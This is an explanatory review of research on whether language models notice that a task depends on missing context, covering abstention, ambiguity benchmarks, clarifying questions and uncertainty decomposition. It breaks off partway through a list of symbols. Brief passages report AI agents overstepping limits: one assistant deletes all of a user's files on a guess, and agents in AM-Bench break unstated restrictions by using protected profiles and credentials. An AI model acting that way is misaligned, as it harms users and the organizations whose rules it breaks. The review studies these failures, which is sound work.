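# Can language models recognize when a task depends on context they were never given?

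## What it means for a task to depend on missing context

A language model works from what it learned in training and the text in front of it. Sometimes the correct response depends on a fact that neither contains, such as a customer's budget, one company's definition of "active user", or the contents of a file that the sender forgot to attach. Missing context is information that a correct response requires but that the model did not receive and cannot work out or look up. More knowledge or better reasoning does not recover this information, so the model has to recognize that it is absent.

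*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) lists "Send the report to the team" among its examples of incomplete instructions. If the user belongs to three teams, an assistant with access to email has several options. It can guess silently, picking whichever team the conversation mentioned last. It can pick a team and tell the user which one it chose. It can check the calendar, which may show that only the finance team meets about this report tomorrow. It can ask the user, "Which team?" Or it can decline to send anything until someone names a recipient, which researchers call abstention. The best option depends on the circumstances. Asking wastes the user's time if the calendar settles the matter. If the report lists salaries, telling the user which team was chosen comes too late, because the email has already gone.

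A language model can always guess silently because of how it produces text. The model uses everything in its prompt to compute a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. This procedure doesn't stop when a needed fact is missing. Some continuation is always likelier than the rest, and the model can fill in a typical value from its training data. A question such as "Which team?" is also a continuation, and the model produces it only if training has made it likely at that point.

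In *Position*, Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) describe the silent guess as filling in missing information from the model's priors, which gives the user an answer based on unknown assumptions. Such answers can look reliable. In an experiment in *LLMs as Implicit Imputers* (2026), the researchers removed the passage that a question depended on and sampled several answers from the model. For 175 of 400 passages, the answers varied, which is at least a hint that something was missing. For 41, the model gave the same wrong answer every time.

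### Missing context among other causes of error

The error people most often associate with language models is getting a public fact wrong because the model does not know it. For example, a model asked when a small town's railway station opened may invent a year. The real date is in some archive, so the model should search for it or admit that it does not know, and a later model may know it. But nobody knows what copper will cost on a given day ten years from now, so searching cannot settle that question. The model should say that the question is open, and perhaps offer a range with reasons.

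A request is ambiguous when its wording allows two or more readings that call for different responses. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) takes its title from an ambiguous question. "Championship" could mean the second tier of English football or one of many other competitions, and "richest" could refer to a club's revenue or its owner's fortune. If there are only a few readings, a model can answer each one. Otherwise, it should ask which one the user meant.

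Some missing context is private information, which only a particular person or organization holds, such as a preference, a medical fact or an internal rule. For example, someone might ask which of two laptops to buy "within my budget" without naming the budget. The wording is clear and the budget exists, but only the buyer knows it. The model should ask for the figure or say how the answer depends on it ("the cheaper one, if the limit is below 1,000 euros").

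Distinguishing these cases matters because a remedy for one does not help with another. A web search can find the railway station but not the budget. Kirchhof and colleagues argue that training on a larger knowledge base cannot fill a gap like the budget either, because the gap arises when the user types the request. This is one reason the standard split of uncertainty into reducible and irreducible parts fits conversations poorly.

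The laptop request is underspecified, meaning that it leaves out something needed to determine the correct response. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define this precisely in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* A request is underspecified if the states of affairs consistent with what the model has learned so far lead to different answers, and the missing context is whatever facts would leave only one answer. In their example of a guessing game, a player who knows only that an animal can swim may still have four candidates: shark, dolphin, penguin and turtle. Learning that the animal has gills identifies the shark at once, but identifying the turtle takes three questions, about gills, eggs and feathers, so the definition also gives a measure of how much is missing. A request can omit a detail without being underspecified, as when the three teams in the first example share one mailing list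 and every possibility leads to the same email.

Authors disagree on how to distinguish ambiguity from underspecification. For Huang and colleagues, an ambiguous request leaves open which problem the user is posing, while an underspecified one states the problem clearly but lacks a fact needed to solve it. Pu and colleagues draw a similar line, but they classify "Send the report to the team" as missing information, even though "the team" has several readings. The taxonomy in *Who is the richest club in the championship?* counts both missing components and words with several possible referents as underspecification. Many requests fit both descriptions, and the label matters little for whether a model notices the missing context, because a model that lacks the one fact from the user that would settle its response faces the same problem under either label.

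### The steps of recognition

Recognizing missing context takes four steps. The model has to notice that something is missing, identify what it is, judge whether it can infer the fact or look it up, and act on that judgment. In the example of the report and the three teams, the model has to notice that the request is incomplete and identify the email's recipient, rather than, say, the file format, as the missing detail. It then has to judge whether the calendar or earlier emails would reveal the recipient. If so, it should check them; otherwise, it should ask the user.

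A model can succeed at one step and fail at the next. For example, it may notice that information is missing but ask only for "more details", which leaves the user to work out what to provide. Huang and colleagues scored several of these abilities separately and found that models often recognized that they needed more information but underestimated how much.

A model can misjudge whether a fact is within reach. It may ask the user for something it could find by looking in a folder, or search the web for a figure that only the user knows. Pu and colleagues include this judgment in how they construct test tasks. A language model rates each detail in a complete task for criticality (would the task fail without it?) and guessability (could the context supply it?), scoring each as 0, 0.5 or 1. The detail's priority for removal is its criticality multiplied by one minus its guessability. A crucial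 detail therefore scores 1 if nothing else in the task reveals it and 0 if anyone could infer it.

Those estimates are only predictions, so Pu and colleagues then run agents on the shortened tasks. An agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. It can open folders, read documents and query databases, so it may be able to find a detail missing from the request with a few commands. If agents keep succeeding without that detail in the request, the researchers class the omission as benign. This check is sensible because whether a fact is missing depends on what the model can reach as well as on what the user wrote.

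When a research question lacks details, an agent writing a report can fill them in without the reader noticing. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed details from research questions and sorted the agents' responses by whether the agent missed the gap, noticed it but proceeded on a stated assumption, or asked the user. Agents most often missed the gap, and those that noticed it usually made an assumption instead of asking. With the details gone, a larger share of the words in the agents' search queries appeared neither in the user's question nor in any document the agent had retrieved, so those words probably came from the model's training. The citations still supported the agents' claims about as well as before, so a reader could receive a well-sourced report on a question slightly different from the one they had in mind. Wen and colleagues conclude that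 such agents must learn to distinguish gaps they can fill by searching more from gaps that only the user can fill.

A model that correctly recognizes missing context must still decide what to do about it. Kirchhof and colleagues note that it can go too far, by asking so many questions that the user loses interest or by covering every possibility in an answer too long or too vague to use. Asking also achieves nothing if the user doesn't know the missing fact. Questions from agents are more disruptive, because they interrupt someone who has moved on to other work and stall the task until the reply comes. But a wrong guess can also do harm, which is sometimes permanent. In the Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. OpenAI advises models to reason about which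 actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask where appropriate. An assistant following this advice could sort the files into folders without asking, but check with the user before deleting any.

A model can also answer correctly without taking any of the four steps. Huang and colleagues gave one mid-sized model multiple-choice medical questions with only the initial information about each patient and no chance to ask for more. It chose correctly in roughly 60 to 70% of cases, compared with nearly 90% when it had the full record. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that a model had the information it needed, or that it knew whether anything was missing.

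### Gaps with and without a trace

Missing context is easier to notice when the request itself shows that something is missing. If a user writes "Summarize the attached contract" without attaching a file, the model only has to compare the request with what it received. Visible evidence also helped in *AbsenceBench* (2025), which tests whether models can detect text that someone has removed from a document. Models performed poorly overall but did substantially better when a placeholder marked each omission.

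Not every trace of a missing detail helps a model notice the gap, though. Pu and colleagues compared several ways of removing a detail, using Gemini 3 Flash. When they replaced the detail with a vague phrase such as "the file", agents often made confident, wrong assumptions, whereas deleting it sometimes let them see that something was missing. The two results are compatible if what matters is how obvious the gap is, because a placeholder clearly marks missing information, while "the file" implies that the reader already knows which file is meant.

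Some omissions can't be detected from the text that remains. In another example from Pu and colleagues, removing the age range from "Find me all users between the age of 18-34" leaves "Find me all users", which is a complete and sensible but different request. They rightly drop such cases from their benchmark, since an agent that lists every user has correctly followed the request it was given.

Unstated prohibitions are harder to set aside, because people rely on them all the time. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) collects requests with requirements that users expect to be met but never mention. Someone who asks an agent to forward a project's email thread to a new vendor does not want the vendor to read the internal comments on pricing. Someone who asks it to delete old documents to free up space expects it to keep files that belong to active projects or have no backup.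 Neither request looks incomplete. A model can catch the problem only by using background knowledge about such tasks, for instance that long email threads often contain candid remarks and that an old file may be the only copy.

Asking the user a general question may not reveal these expectations. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, calls them "background desiderata", meaning standards that a user might not mention even when asked to spell out their goals. Its example is a programmer who would not want the model to switch to a different coding language. Few people would think to say so beforehand, so the model has to consider the possibility itself and either respect the preference or ask about it specifically.

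In *The Severance Problem*, Litvak and Liu (2026) argue that a model asks only about categories of information it already regards as relevant. They distinguish lacking a fact from being unaware that a fact of that kind might exist. Their example is a user who asks whether to take a job offer. A model may well ask about standard considerations such as salary, commute and start date, but it is less likely to ask whether the user's partner has just lost a job or whether a child is dreading a new school. Background knowledge can add to the categories a model asks about. A request for help with marathon training reads the same whether or not the runner has a heart condition, but a good coach asks every beginner about their heart.

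Other rules can't be inferred from general knowledge. For example, a company may forbid its staff to query a particular database for its own reasons. If the rule appears in a policy file, an agent can find it. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter had two experts check that the hidden requirements in their scenarios were discoverable and matched expectations that users share. If the rule appears nowhere, the agent can't tell the forbidden database from a permitted one. The most it can do is ask before taking the kinds of action that organizations often restrict.

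In *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), agents that weren't told the relevant restrictions completed the task in 77.5% of runs but stayed within the restrictions in only 4.7%. Some of these restrictions barred access to protected profiles and credentials, and a cautious newcomer might have asked before using those. But if nothing hinted at a rule, breaking it is only weak evidence that an agent can't notice missing context.

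## Early tests of abstention and clarification, up to 2024

Research on when a machine should decline to answer began decades before language models, with classifiers, which sort inputs such as scanned letters or photographs into fixed categories. Between 2018 and 2024, researchers applied measures from that work to language models, first using questions that a given passage could not answer and then questions that had more than one meaning. The models they tested are obsolete, but newer benchmarks reuse some of the questions and most of the measures.

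### Selective prediction

In selective prediction, a system answers only when its confidence score exceeds a threshold and abstains otherwise. The idea goes back to C. K. Chow's 1957 work on character recognition, which let a machine reject a character instead of guessing. *Leveraging Uncertainty in Deep Learning for Selective Classification* (2019) describes his approach as finding the best threshold given the penalty for each outcome. Suppose the penalty is 10 for a wrong answer, 1 for abstaining and 0 for a right answer. The expected penalty for answering is then 10 times the chance of error, so the system should answer only if that chance is below one in ten.

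People can rarely state such costs. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives the example of an autopilot that hands control back to the driver, and asks the reader to imagine assigning a cost to the handover. In 2010, El-Yaniv and Wiener had already dropped the costs and described a system by its coverage, the share of inputs it answers, and its selective risk, the share of those answers that are wrong.

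Selective classification pairs a classifier with a selection function, which decides whether the system answers an input or abstains. Coverage is the fraction of inputs the system answers, and selective risk is the fraction of those answers that are wrong. Lowering the threshold for answering raises coverage and usually raises risk as well, and a risk-coverage curve plots one against the other. A developer can use the curve to cap the risk and answer as many inputs as possible, or to fix a minimum coverage and make as few errors as possible, as *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) sets out.

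Geifman and El-Yaniv tested abstention with image classifiers. Their method ranks a sample of labelled images by the network's confidence, then searches for a confidence threshold that keeps the error rate below a target, allowing for sampling error. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the network answered for almost 60% of the images, and they could guarantee with 99.9% probability that the right label would be missing from its top five guesses for at most 2% of those. However, the guarantee holds only if new inputs come from the same distribution as the labelled sample, so it doesn't cover requests with missing context if the sample contained none.

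A few such requests can sharply increase a system's risk. Suppose a system receives 100 questions, answers the 60 it is most confident about and gets 3 wrong, so its risk is 5%. Then ten more requests arrive, each lacking a needed fact, like the laptop buyer's unstated budget. The system fills in a typical value each time and answers all ten confidently, getting 3 right by luck and 7 wrong. It has now made 10 errors in 70 answers, so its risk is 14%.

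A stricter threshold would filter out the ten answers if the system were less confident in them than in the rest. But if it is as confident in them as in its best ordinary answers, a stricter threshold might discard 30 ordinary answers, including all 3 wrong ones, and still keep all ten.

| Situation | Requests | Answered | Wrong | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions only | 100 | 60 | 3 | 60% | 5% |
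| Ten requests with a missing fact added | 110 | 70 | 10 | 64% | 14% |
| Same requests, stricter threshold | 110 | 40 | 7 | 36% | 17.5% |

The stricter threshold removes every ordinary error but makes the remaining answers less reliable. A threshold high enough to remove the other seven errors would also reject the system's best answers. No threshold can separate two groups of answers that have the same confidence, so the system needs some other way to detect that it made up the budget.

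### Questions that a passage does not answer

The first large test of this kind for text came from reading comprehension. In the original SQuAD, a Stanford dataset of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, every question had an answer in its paragraph. A system could do well by picking the phrase that seemed most related to the question, without checking that the phrase answered it. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) therefore introduced SQuAD 2.0, which adds 53,775 questions that the paragraphs do not answer.

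Paid crowdworkers wrote these questions after seeing the original ones as examples. Each new question had to refer to things in the paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible wrong answer of the type the question asked for. For example, one paragraph mentions an unnamed 1937 treaty that banned the hunting of certain whales, and then the Bald Eagle Protection Act. The paragraph doesn't answer the question "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?", but the act is a plausible wrong answer. In a sample of 100 such questions, the most common tricks were swapping a name, number or date (21%) and using an antonym (20%). Another 7% turned out to be answerable.

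About half the test questions in SQuAD 2.0 had no answer. Answers earned credit for overlap with the correct phrase, and abstaining earned full credit when a question had no answer. Always abstaining scored 48.9, the best of three systems scored 66.3, and people scored 89.5. The same system design had scored 85.8 on the original SQuAD. When systems wrongly answered an unanswerable question, they gave exactly the planted wrong answer about half the time, as did people.

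Rajpurkar and colleagues also made unanswerable questions automatically, by pairing questions with other paragraphs from the same article or by swapping words according to rules. The best scores on these versions were 15 to 22 points higher than on the carefully written questions. A benchmark can therefore make abstention look easy if its unanswerable questions are crudely made.

SQuAD 2.0 tests whether a system notices that a fact is absent from a passage, which is narrower than noticing missing context. A web search would turn up the name of the whale treaty, but the systems could neither search nor ask, so abstaining was the right response to every gap. *Question Answering for Privacy Policies* (2019) criticized this approach for treating all unanswerable questions alike. In that study, legal experts examined 573 unanswerable questions about companies' privacy policies. Of the relevant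 questions, 32% were vague or ambiguous. Of those that were relevant and well-formed, 95.7% concerned something that a privacy policy could reasonably be expected to cover but the policy at hand did not. Vague or ambiguous questions need rewording, but when the policy doesn't cover a topic, the user would probably like to know that.

SQuAD 2.0 is still in use. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on 20 datasets, including this one. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining. On average, Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters did about equally well. Those models are now outdated too, so the result is weak evidence about current ones. But it shows that after seven years of rapid progress in answering questions, models still did not reliably abstain when they should.

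Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) tested whether a confidence threshold could pick out unanswerable questions, though their main interest in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* was unfamiliar questions. They trained BERT, an early language model, on the original SQuAD, then tested it on an equal mix of SQuAD questions and questions from another dataset. The model was overconfident on the unfamiliar questions. When it gave an answer a probability of 0.6, it was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD questions but only 45% of the time on the others.

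To correct for this, they trained a second, much simpler model to predict whether BERT's answer would be right. It used the lengths of the passage and the answer, along with BERT's five highest probabilities, and its training data included unfamiliar questions from a third dataset. When the system used BERT's own probabilities to decide which questions to answer, it could answer 48.2% of them with 80% accuracy. The second model raised this share to 56.1%. Ranking every correct answer above every wrong one would have raised it to 74.9%.

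The same scores were nearly useless for finding unanswerable questions. Kamath and colleagues chose the best threshold they could and treated every SQuAD 2.0 question that scored below it as unanswerable. This scored 53.1 with BERT's probabilities and 54.0 with the second model, compared with 48.9 for always giving the more common response. They explain that selective prediction is meant to detect questions the model would get wrong, whereas SQuAD 2.0 contains questions that nobody could answer from the passage. Unfamiliar questions tend to look different from the training data, but unanswerable ones look just like answerable ones, so the model's confidence barely drops, as in the worked example above.

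### Asking a model whether it knows

BERT could only select a phrase from a passage, but models that write free text can also respond to questions about their own answers, so researchers began asking them such questions. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) did this at Anthropic in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, using models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. They first checked calibration, meaning whether answers the model gives a 70% probability are right about 70% of the time. The largest model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options.

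Then they replaced the last option in each question with "none of the above". Accuracy and calibration both dropped sharply. The model chose the new option too rarely, even after seeing 20 worked examples. It could compare the other options but often failed to recognize when all of them were wrong. This is a discouraging sign for tasks with missing context, where the right response also lies outside the obvious candidates.

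The researchers had more success when they asked the model to judge its own answers. The model wrote an answer, read it in a new prompt, and gave the probability, called P(True), that the answer was true. Answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were much more likely to be correct than answers in general. On tasks with short answers, the model judged an answer better when it could compare it with several others it had written.

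They also trained the model to predict the probability that it could answer a question before it tried, which they called P(IK), for "I know". For each trivia question, they sampled 30 answers and used the share of correct ones as the target. They measured the predictions with AUROC, the chance that a question the model could answer received a higher score than one it could not, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The AUROC was 0.864 on new trivia questions. Without further training, the model reached 0.928 on arithmetic but only 0.687 on programming problems, 0.624 on mathematical word problems and 0.606 on completing stories.

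P(IK) rose when the researchers put a relevant document before the question, although they had trained the score on questions alone. The score therefore depended on what was in the prompt as well as on what the model had learned, as any detector of missing context must.

P(IK) has limits as such a detector, though. Its training target counts lucky guesses as knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with the example "Name a composite integer in the range [1,100]". A model that picks numbers at random will be right about three quarters of the time, so it will seem to know the answer fairly well. Huang and colleagues' medical questions, which a model could often guess, have the same problem. A low P(IK) also doesn't show whether the model should search for the fact or ask the user for it. In addition, the training questions all had public answers.

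Later work has tried to make models' reports of what they know match what they can answer. In an example from *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026), a model correctly named lignite as a brown, fibrous type of coal. But when asked first whether it knew the answer, the same model replied that it did not. Further training removed the inconsistency in this case. A model could report its own knowledge consistently, however, and still fail to notice that a user had left out context the task depends on, such as a budget.

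### Ambiguous questions

*AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020) studied questions that have several answers because they have several meanings. Annotators searched Wikipedia for every plausible answer to 14,042 questions that people had typed into Google, then rewrote each ambiguous question once per answer, changing as little as possible. For example, "when did it come out?", asked about the first Harry Potter film, becomes two questions, one about its London premiere on 4 November 2001 and one about its opening in cinemas on 16 November.

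More than half of the questions in the development and test sets had several answers. In a sample of 100, the most common source of ambiguity was which event a question referred to (39%), as in the film example. Other sources included which exact property the user wanted (27%), such as an episode count with or without a special, and which of several people or things a name referred to (23%).

Systems did poorly on this task. The best one scored 35.9 out of 100 for finding the right set of answers, and 26.0 on questions with more than one answer. Min and colleagues also trained a classifier to judge from the question alone whether it was ambiguous. It was right 67% of the time, compared with 60% for always choosing the more common label. They concluded that systems have to read the evidence to find the ambiguity. This makes sense because someone who asks when a film came out usually doesn't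 know that there are two release dates, so the question gives no hint of the second one.

Min and colleagues left clarifying questions out of the task because they preferred to give the user all the answers at once rather than prolong the conversation. That works well when the possible answers are two release dates, but not when the answer depends on private information such as the user's budget. *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) moved closer to asking by pairing each of 5,653 ambiguous questions with a clarifying question that a language model had drafted and people had revised where needed.

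*Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) has since cast doubt on some of the AmbigQA labels. It counts a question as ambiguous only if its valid answers cannot all be true under one reading. "What is the capital of Georgia?" is ambiguous because Tbilisi and Atlanta are capitals of different Georgias, but "Where is the oldest bristlecone pine tree located?" is not, because a peak, a state and a country can all correctly describe the same place. By this standard, 206 of the questions that earlier methods had flagged as ambiguous are not, and systems were right to answer them without asking for clarification.

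Lee and colleagues also trained a detector on their own set of 4,703 questions and scored it with F1, which combines the share of its flags that are correct with the share of real cases it finds. It scored 99.8 out of 100 on visibly broken queries such as "where is the", but only 65.9 on well-formed questions with conflicting readings. The underlying language model was fairly small, so a current frontier model may do better, but the contrast fits the earlier finding that obvious gaps are much easier to detect. The researchers left out questions that depend on the user, such as "What's my IP address?", to keep the correct answers stable, so this line of testing still excluded private information six years after AmbigQA.

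### Clarifying questions

Two other projects made asking a clarifying question part of the test. ClariQ (Aliannejadi and colleagues, 2020) came out of research on web search. Its requests are short and often broad, and a system has to judge how much each one needs clarifying and then find a good question to ask. CLAM (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2022) applied the idea to general language models. It prompts the model to decide whether a question is ambiguous, ask for clarification only if it is, and answer once it has the reply. To test this at scale, a second language model that knew the intended meaning played the user. Later benchmarks for agents rely heavily on such simulated users.

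By 2024 there were many small tests, each covering one or two kinds of ambiguity. *CLAMBER* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2024) combined them into a benchmark of about 12,000 queries in eight categories. In four of these, the query lacks a detail about a person, time, place or other part of the task. "Suggest me some gifts for my mother" leaves out the mother's tastes, and "How many goals did Argentina score in the World Cup?" leaves out the year. The other four cover words with two meanings, pronouns with no clear referent, invented things that no model could have learned about, and instructions that fit more than one rule.

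One study tested whether five models could tell ambiguous queries from clear ones. The best, ChatGPT (then GPT-3.5), was right 54.25% of the time on average, not much better than a coin toss. The smaller models, from the Llama 2 and Vicuna families, scored between 46% and 52% and tended to call almost everything ambiguous. Asking ChatGPT to analyze the query before deciding raised its accuracy to 57.4%, while showing it two examples instead lowered it to 51.7%.

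The category closest to private information covers missing personal details. Zhang and colleagues describe ChatGPT's 68.8% accuracy in this category as exceptionally good. That seems too generous, because they report that this part of the test had 800 clear queries and 200 ambiguous ones, so a program that called every query clear would have scored 80%.

ChatGPT's clarifying questions were no better. Human raters judged about half of them helpful. The researchers sampled failed questions from each category and sorted them by type of error. In the four categories with a missing detail, an average of 52% of the failed questions were about the wrong aspect of the request.

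GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, and the benchmark's categories have drawn criticism. Lee and colleagues point out that the categories overlap, since "How should I organize my desk?" fits both the one for missing personal details and the one for other missing details. They also object to a category that depends on a particular model's knowledge, because the same query about an unfamiliar product would stop being ambiguous once a newer model had been trained on text about it. When they put CLAMBER's categories into the prompt of a 14-billion-parameter model, it recognized clear questions with an F1 of 36.7, compared with 64.8 for their own categories. However, the comparison used data labelled by their own definition, which probably favored their categories.

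### Asking only where it helps

Most questions in these tests were one line long and concerned public facts, so a well-informed system could often list the possible answers or look them up. Only 762 of CLAMBER's queries, about 6%, were ambiguous because they lacked a personal detail. AmbigQA required some searching, but the system had the user's whole request from the start. None of the tests involved a long task in which missing context becomes apparent halfway through, after the system has acted on a guess.

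The early tests also either did not penalize unnecessary questions or counted each as one mistake, the same as a missed question. In practice, failing to ask can do far more harm than asking needlessly, as with the assistant that deletes a user's files. Scores that ignore this difference cannot show whether a system asks at sensible times.

In *Clarify When Necessary*, Zhang and Choi (2023) took the first step toward measuring how well systems choose when to ask for clarification. They observed that many ambiguous requests have one reading that nearly everyone intends. "She's from Boston" could refer to Boston, Georgia, but asking about it would usually waste time. They also noted that how often a system should ask depends on the stakes and the user. They therefore gave each system a budget that allowed clarification on, say, 10% of requests, and measured how much its overall performance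 improved, rather than labeling each request as needing a question or not.

To use the budget well, a system has to rank requests by how much a reply from the user would help. This resembles selective prediction, except that a selective predictor ranks answers by how likely they are to be wrong. Clarification does not fix every likely error. If a model has never heard of a singer, learning which of the singer's albums the user means will not help it answer. The best requests to clarify are those where the model is unsure what the user wants but would know the answer if the user explained.

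Zhang and Choi proposed a method called INTENT-SIM for finding requests that need clarification. The model first writes a clarifying question about the request, then plays the user and answers it ten times. A second program groups answers that mean the same thing, and the method computes the entropy of the groups, a measure of how evenly the answers are spread. For example, "How many Grammy Awards does Whitney Houston have?" could refer to awards won or to nominations. Of the simulated users, 80% meant awards won, which gives an entropy of 0.72 bits. When the task was to translate a sentence containing the word "trunk", 60% meant part of a car and 40% a storage chest, which gives 0.97 bits. If the system could ask only one question, it would ask about the trunk because the entropy is higher.

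The tests covered question answering with AmbigQA data, translation from English to French, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Clarification often helped. It raised GPT-3's accuracy on the ambiguous AmbigQA questions from 51.8% to 61.8% when the intended readings were about as common as in real use, and from 22.7% to 40.8% when every reading counted equally. Guessing without asking does the most harm when the user intends a rare reading, and an average over typical users hides much of that harm.

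Choosing when to ask worked less well. A system that asks for clarification on a random 10% of questions gets, on average, 10% of the total possible improvement. With GPT-3 on AmbigQA, INTENT-SIM got 17% of the improvement by asking about 10% of questions, and 49% by asking about 30%. In its best case, with a small Llama 2 model judging pairs of sentences, it got 24% by asking about 10%. But with the same small model on AmbigQA, it got only 6%, worse than random.

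The AUROC results were similar. AUROC here measures how well the method separates requests that clarification would improve from the rest, and it ranged from 0.50 to 0.63. Zhang and Choi attribute this partly to using only ten simulated answers, which gives many requests identical scores. An existing method that measured disagreement among the model's answers, without simulating a user, did equally well with GPT-3 on AmbigQA at every budget they reported, which weakens the case for simulating users.

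The experiment also did not test whether a model could find the right question to ask. INTENT-SIM generated its own question to estimate uncertainty, but the questions used for the results came from GPT-3.5, which was given the possible readings in advance. This was a reasonable way to study the timing of questions separately from their quality, but when a user omits a budget or forgets to attach a file, the model gets no list of possibilities.

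INTENT-SIM has performed poorly in later comparisons. When Lee and colleagues ran it with a newer 14-billion-parameter model, it classified most clear questions as ambiguous, scoring an F1 of 15.9 on the clear ones. With an older Llama 2 model, it scored 66.6 on clear questions but only 41.8 on ambiguous ones. Lee and colleagues criticize such methods more generally because varied answers need not conflict. For example, "How should I organize my desk?" has many good answers, and the user may be happy with any of them.

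According to a survey cited in *Let Me Clarify* (2026), research on ambiguity has shifted toward systems that detect it and then try to resolve it through interaction with users. Researchers have also begun to question the assumption, built into a fixed budget for questions, that all questions are equally burdensome and come before any work begins. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), Gulati, Gupta and colleagues gave agents a missing fact at different points in a task. On one set of tasks with an unclear goal, agents that learned the goal 10% of the way through succeeded in at least one of three attempts 78% of the time, compared with 40% for agents that never learned it. By 70% of the way through, learning the goal no longer helped.

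## Separating missing input from other kinds of uncertainty

A low confidence score shows that a model is unsure, but not why. The model may be unsure when a railway station opened because it never learned the date, or unsure which laptop to recommend because the buyer never gave a budget.

Researchers usually divide uncertainty into two types. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's own ignorance, so a better model would have less of it with the same input. Aleatoric uncertainty is what remains even for the best possible predictor with that input. The missing budget and the result of a future coin toss both count as aleatoric, because no amount of training would reveal either one. But the buyer could resolve the uncertainty about the budget in seconds by stating it, which nobody can do for a toss that hasn't happened yet.

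Some models show little uncertainty when context is missing. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), models often chose an arbitrary reading of an ambiguous question and answered it with apparent confidence. Their uncertainty scores were lower on these questions than on questions they got wrong. Sampling more answers to the same prompt helps little if none of the answers reflects another reading.

### Changing the prompt to see whether the answer changes

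One way to detect missing context is to add different clarifications to a question and compare the answers, as Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023) did in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*. For the question "Who is the president of this country?", one language model writes clarifications such as "This country refers to the US", and the model under test answers the question with each clarification attached. If it names a different person each time, the answer depends on something the question left out.

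Hou and colleagues measure this with entropy. If the possible answers have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. It is 0 when one answer is certain and 1 when there are two equally likely answers. They compute the entropy of the pooled answers from all the clarifications, then subtract the average entropy of the answers under each clarification. The difference is the mutual information between the answer and the clarification, which they treat as the aleatoric uncertainty caused by the prompt. The subtracted average measures how uncertain the model's answer remains after a clarification. They treat it as epistemic uncertainty, assuming that unclear input is the only source of aleatoric uncertainty.

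In a test on 200 AmbigQA questions, GPT-4 wrote the clarifications and GPT-3.5 answered. Mutual information separated ambiguous questions from clear ones with an AUROC of 0.717, compared with 0.549 for the entropy of the answers to the original question.

The researchers compute these entropies by sorting answers into groups with the same meaning, so any two answers count as either equivalent or different. Walha, Gruber and colleagues (2025) allow for degrees of similarity in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models*. They turn each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar sentences close together, and use von Neumann entropy, a measure from quantum physics that takes those distances into account. With the 14-billion-parameter model Phi-4, their method reached an AUROC of 0.692 on AmbigQA, compared with 0.635 for Hou and colleagues' method. With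 the much larger Llama 4 Maverick, the AUROC rose only from 0.595 to 0.604.

Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026) go further in *From Answers to Interpretations* by measuring only how varied the clarifications are, without using the answers. They point out that a model that knows little may repeat the same guess under every reading, which hides a real ambiguity, or may give different answers to two clarifications that mean the same thing. Their method had an average AUROC of 0.633 on three benchmarks, against 0.609 for methods that compare answers, and generated between 4 and 26 times fewer tokens.

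Whether a model should ask the user what they meant depends partly on whether the possible meanings lead to different answers. "What is the tallest building in the world?" could refer to height measured to the tip or to the highest occupied floor, and Nahum and colleagues note that both may lead to the same building. They still count the question as ambiguous because the distinction could matter later in the conversation, but if the building is the same, a user who only wants its name gains nothing from being asked.

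### Why two categories are not enough

Kirchhof and colleagues argue that the categories are part of the problem because their definitions conflict even in toy examples. Suppose a model has narrowed its view of an event to two theories: it is certain to happen, or it is certain not to. Epistemic uncertainty is maximal here for researchers who define it as disagreement between the remaining theories, but close to zero for those who define it by how many theories remain. Kirchhof and colleagues also cite a comparison of many methods in which the aleatoric and epistemic scores had rank correlations of 0.8 to 0.999, so the two scores measured nearly the same thing.

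Conversation makes reducible and irreducible uncertainty even harder to separate, because a chatbot can change its own input by asking a question. Given only the laptop request, the uncertainty about the budget is irreducible. It becomes reducible if the chatbot can ask, and irreducible again if the buyer hasn't decided. Kirchhof and colleagues draw on an argument from engineering that the labels only reflect which uncertainties someone intends to reduce. They grant that the old terms remain useful in training, for example when choosing which data to collect next.

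For conversations, they propose a separate category, underspecification uncertainty, which covers both missing facts and doubt about what the task is. They write the model's prediction as an average over the tasks the user might have in mind, weighted by how likely each task is given the conversation so far. This shows where the extra uncertainty enters the prediction, but it doesn't yet measure how much of the total comes from what the user left out.

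### Three parts of the expected loss

Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026) provide that measure in *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*. They avoid the dispute over what counts as reducible by stating exactly which information the predictor receives. They define the value of a clarification as how much the best possible prediction improves when it is based on the complete request instead of only the user's text.

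Their example is the prompt "Who won the race?" The derivation uses these symbols:

- x is the text that the user wrote.
- z is a complete request that the user might have in mind, such as a question about one particular race. They call it an intent.
- p(z | x) is the probability of each intent given the text.
- y is the correct answer.
- p_z is the true distribution of y once the intent z is known.
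- p is the true distribution of y given only x. It is the average of p_z over the intents, weighted by p(z | x).
- q is the distribution that the model predicts.
- ℓ(q, y) is the loss when the model predicts q and the answer is y.
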